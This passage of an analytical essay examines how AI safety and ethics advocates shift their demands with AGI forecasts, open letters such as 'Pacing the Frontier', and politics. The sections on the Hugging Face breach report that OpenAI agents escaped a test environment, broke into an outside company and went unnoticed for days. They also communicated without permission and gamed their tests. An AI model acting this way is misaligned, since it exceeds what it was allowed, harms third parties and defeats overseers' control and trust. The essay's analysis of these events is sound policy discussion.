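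Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explained why a short delay made so little difference to her. She said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it. With that threshold, readers can judge in advance how much news should matter to her. A forecast that moves from 2028 to 2034 stays well within the 30 years, so it gives her no reason to change her priorities. But nothing likely to happen in the next few years could test whether she would change them if AGI seemed more than 30 years away.

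The interviews were with some of the movement's most prominent members. Anyone who had decided the danger was remote and moved on to other work would probably not have been among them, so we can't infer that nobody in the safety camp lost interest.

The safety camp's public demands became stronger during the same period. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a temporary pause. In 2025 it called for a moratorium on superintelligence in a letter that more than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The newsletter's editors evidently weren't hiding evidence against fast progress, since the same issue reported that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of a benchmark made from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video games.

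This seems to count against the idea that timelines drive the safety camp's demands. A more charitable reading is that a ban on superintelligence would restrict today's companies less than a pause on their next model, so people can demand it even if they think superintelligence is ten years away. The letter may also have attracted people who dislike the idea of superintelligence whenever it arrives.

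### "Pacing the Frontier"

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that by early 2026, many experts were again predicting very fast progress. AI companies then began making their own demands. In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* notes that Anthropic had published a similar statement a week earlier.

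On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, summarizes it as a request for help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories said their main reason was a belief about AI capabilities. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

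The 2025 letter was therefore the stronger one, although forecast timelines were longer when it came out. Who signed each letter probably explains the difference better than the forecasts do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres used to lead the campaign for a slowdown, and that company founders and chief scientists have increasingly taken it up. An employee who wants to keep her job can more easily sign a request for preparations than a demand for a ban. OpenAI also helped write the request, according to Altman.

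In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a reader who compared the number of signatures on the letter with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. By this count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has long had close ties to the safety camp, so some of the difference could be due to people who were already concerned about safety choosing to work there.

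A few comments suggest that beliefs about AI capabilities changed what people wanted. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now he kind of wished it were harder. A commenter called Nick wrote that he used to think slowing down was pointless. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers, who might now get enough done in an extra six months for the delay to matter.

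Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signatories had toned down the danger. He called the letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but objected that it didn't say plainly that AI might wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was softer than his own view, but thought it had to be for so many important people to sign. The letter is therefore a poor guide to what any one signatory believes, since some may fear extinction and others may only want the government to have a plan.

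### Two accounts of the Hugging Face breach

The letter appeared shortly after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) describes how the models escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet before breaking in. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and nobody there found out for several days. Both camps learned of the breach at about the same time, so we can compare how they explained it.

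People in the safety camp saw the breach as evidence that companies can't control what they build. Perrigo calls it the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long worried about. The forecaster Peter Wildeford said, "It seems like we don't have full control over our AI systems." Mowshowitz wrote that before the breach he would have called it premature to force companies to slow down. Afterwards he thought OpenAI might have to stop and fix "severe misalignment problems", and that other companies should check whether they had to do the same. He also wanted better testing, more transparency from companies, and preparations for an international agreement.

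Mowshowitz changed what he was asking for, but he had feared extinction for years, so the breach made an existing priority more urgent to him. The news that prompted the change concerned the agents' behavior as well as their capabilities.

The ethics camp and critics close to it talked more about the company. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reports that OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", and that many observers thought it was trying to shift the blame from its executives and engineers to its AI. Milanov's comment about cybersecurity makes a similar point about rogue AI in general. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, wrote that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. She also complained that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents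 as a civilization whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. Olson is a newspaper columnist who belongs to neither camp, but the ethics camp often makes the same demand that people look at the company's decisions.

Some critics objected only to the way people talked about the breach. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who rejected Patel's language but agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must get much better at testing and containing them.

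The journalist Higgins (2026) comes closer to explaining it away in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. Higgins writes that the agents were not "hacking", but following a logical path to an outside server because OpenAI hadn't restricted them properly. Poor restrictions can explain why the agents had the opportunity, but not how they were able to break into a well-known technology company, which Perrigo says they did with a method nobody had seen before.

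The two main accounts are compatible, because OpenAI may have been careless with agents that were also hard to control. OpenAI's own investigators found fault with the agents' behaviour. Olson says they described agents that persisted to an extreme degree with difficult tasks, communicated without permission, and looked for ways to score well without doing what the test was meant to measure.

The camps disagree more about what will happen next. If ordinary security would have stopped the agents and will keep working as they improve, the remedy is to make companies use it. If agents get better at escaping faster than companies get better at containing them, good security only delays escapes, and the case for slowing AI development is stronger. This disagreement is partly about capabilities, and researchers could test that part by putting each new generation of agents in the same well-secured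 environment and recording how often they escape.

Until then, both camps can ask for much of the same thing. Mowshowitz wants better safety protocols, and Milanov wants companies to follow existing cybersecurity standards. A law that required secure test environments and penalized companies that failed to provide them would partly satisfy both.

Other groups also saw the breach as support for what they already wanted. Within about a week of the news, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defence against cyberattacks, and many of them signed a letter against banning models that anyone can download. Safety advocates drew the opposite conclusion, because people can sometimes strip the safeguards from such models. These reactions aren't necessarily biased, since an event may really support an opinion that someone already holds. But when every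 group reacts this way, we learn little about whether any of them would have noticed evidence against its view.

### Competition and politics

Agendas can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with beliefs about AI. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. AI was becoming more capable, so if fear of powerful AI had been the only influence on the policy, Anthropic should have made it stricter. Five months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier".

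He could have wanted both. The signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 10:

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **We slow down** | 7 | 1 |
| **We race** | 9 | 4 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, because 9 is more than 7 and 4 is more than 1. So both race and get 4, although both would prefer the 7 they could get by slowing down together. Now suppose they see a frightening new model, decide that racing is more dangerous than they thought, and lower the 4 to a 2. They still race, because 2 is more than 1, but they have more to gain from an agreement to slow down.

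A company in this position might, in the same year, drop a promise to pause alone and ask for a joint slowdown without changing its beliefs or values. A company that wants to make money might also claim to be in this position as an excuse. The two would behave differently if governments ever offered a binding agreement, because the company making excuses would find reasons to refuse it.

The ethics camp's agenda similarly depends on politics. Data centres were an issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and AI Now has a fellow who works on data centre policy. In October, AI Now helped host an assembly in New York where Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of the state's moratorium on building data centres. The ethics camp was already concerned about AI's energy use, but campaigners now have a mayor's support and voters who are angry about it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh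 suggest that funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields, although they didn't study any of these.

Companies build data centres partly because they and their investors expect AI to become more powerful. Someone who thinks this expectation is absurd has as much reason to oppose the data centres as someone who shares it, and perhaps more, since she thinks the electricity will be wasted. An ethics organization could therefore spend more on the issue every year as the industry grows, even if its staff still believed AGI was a fantasy.
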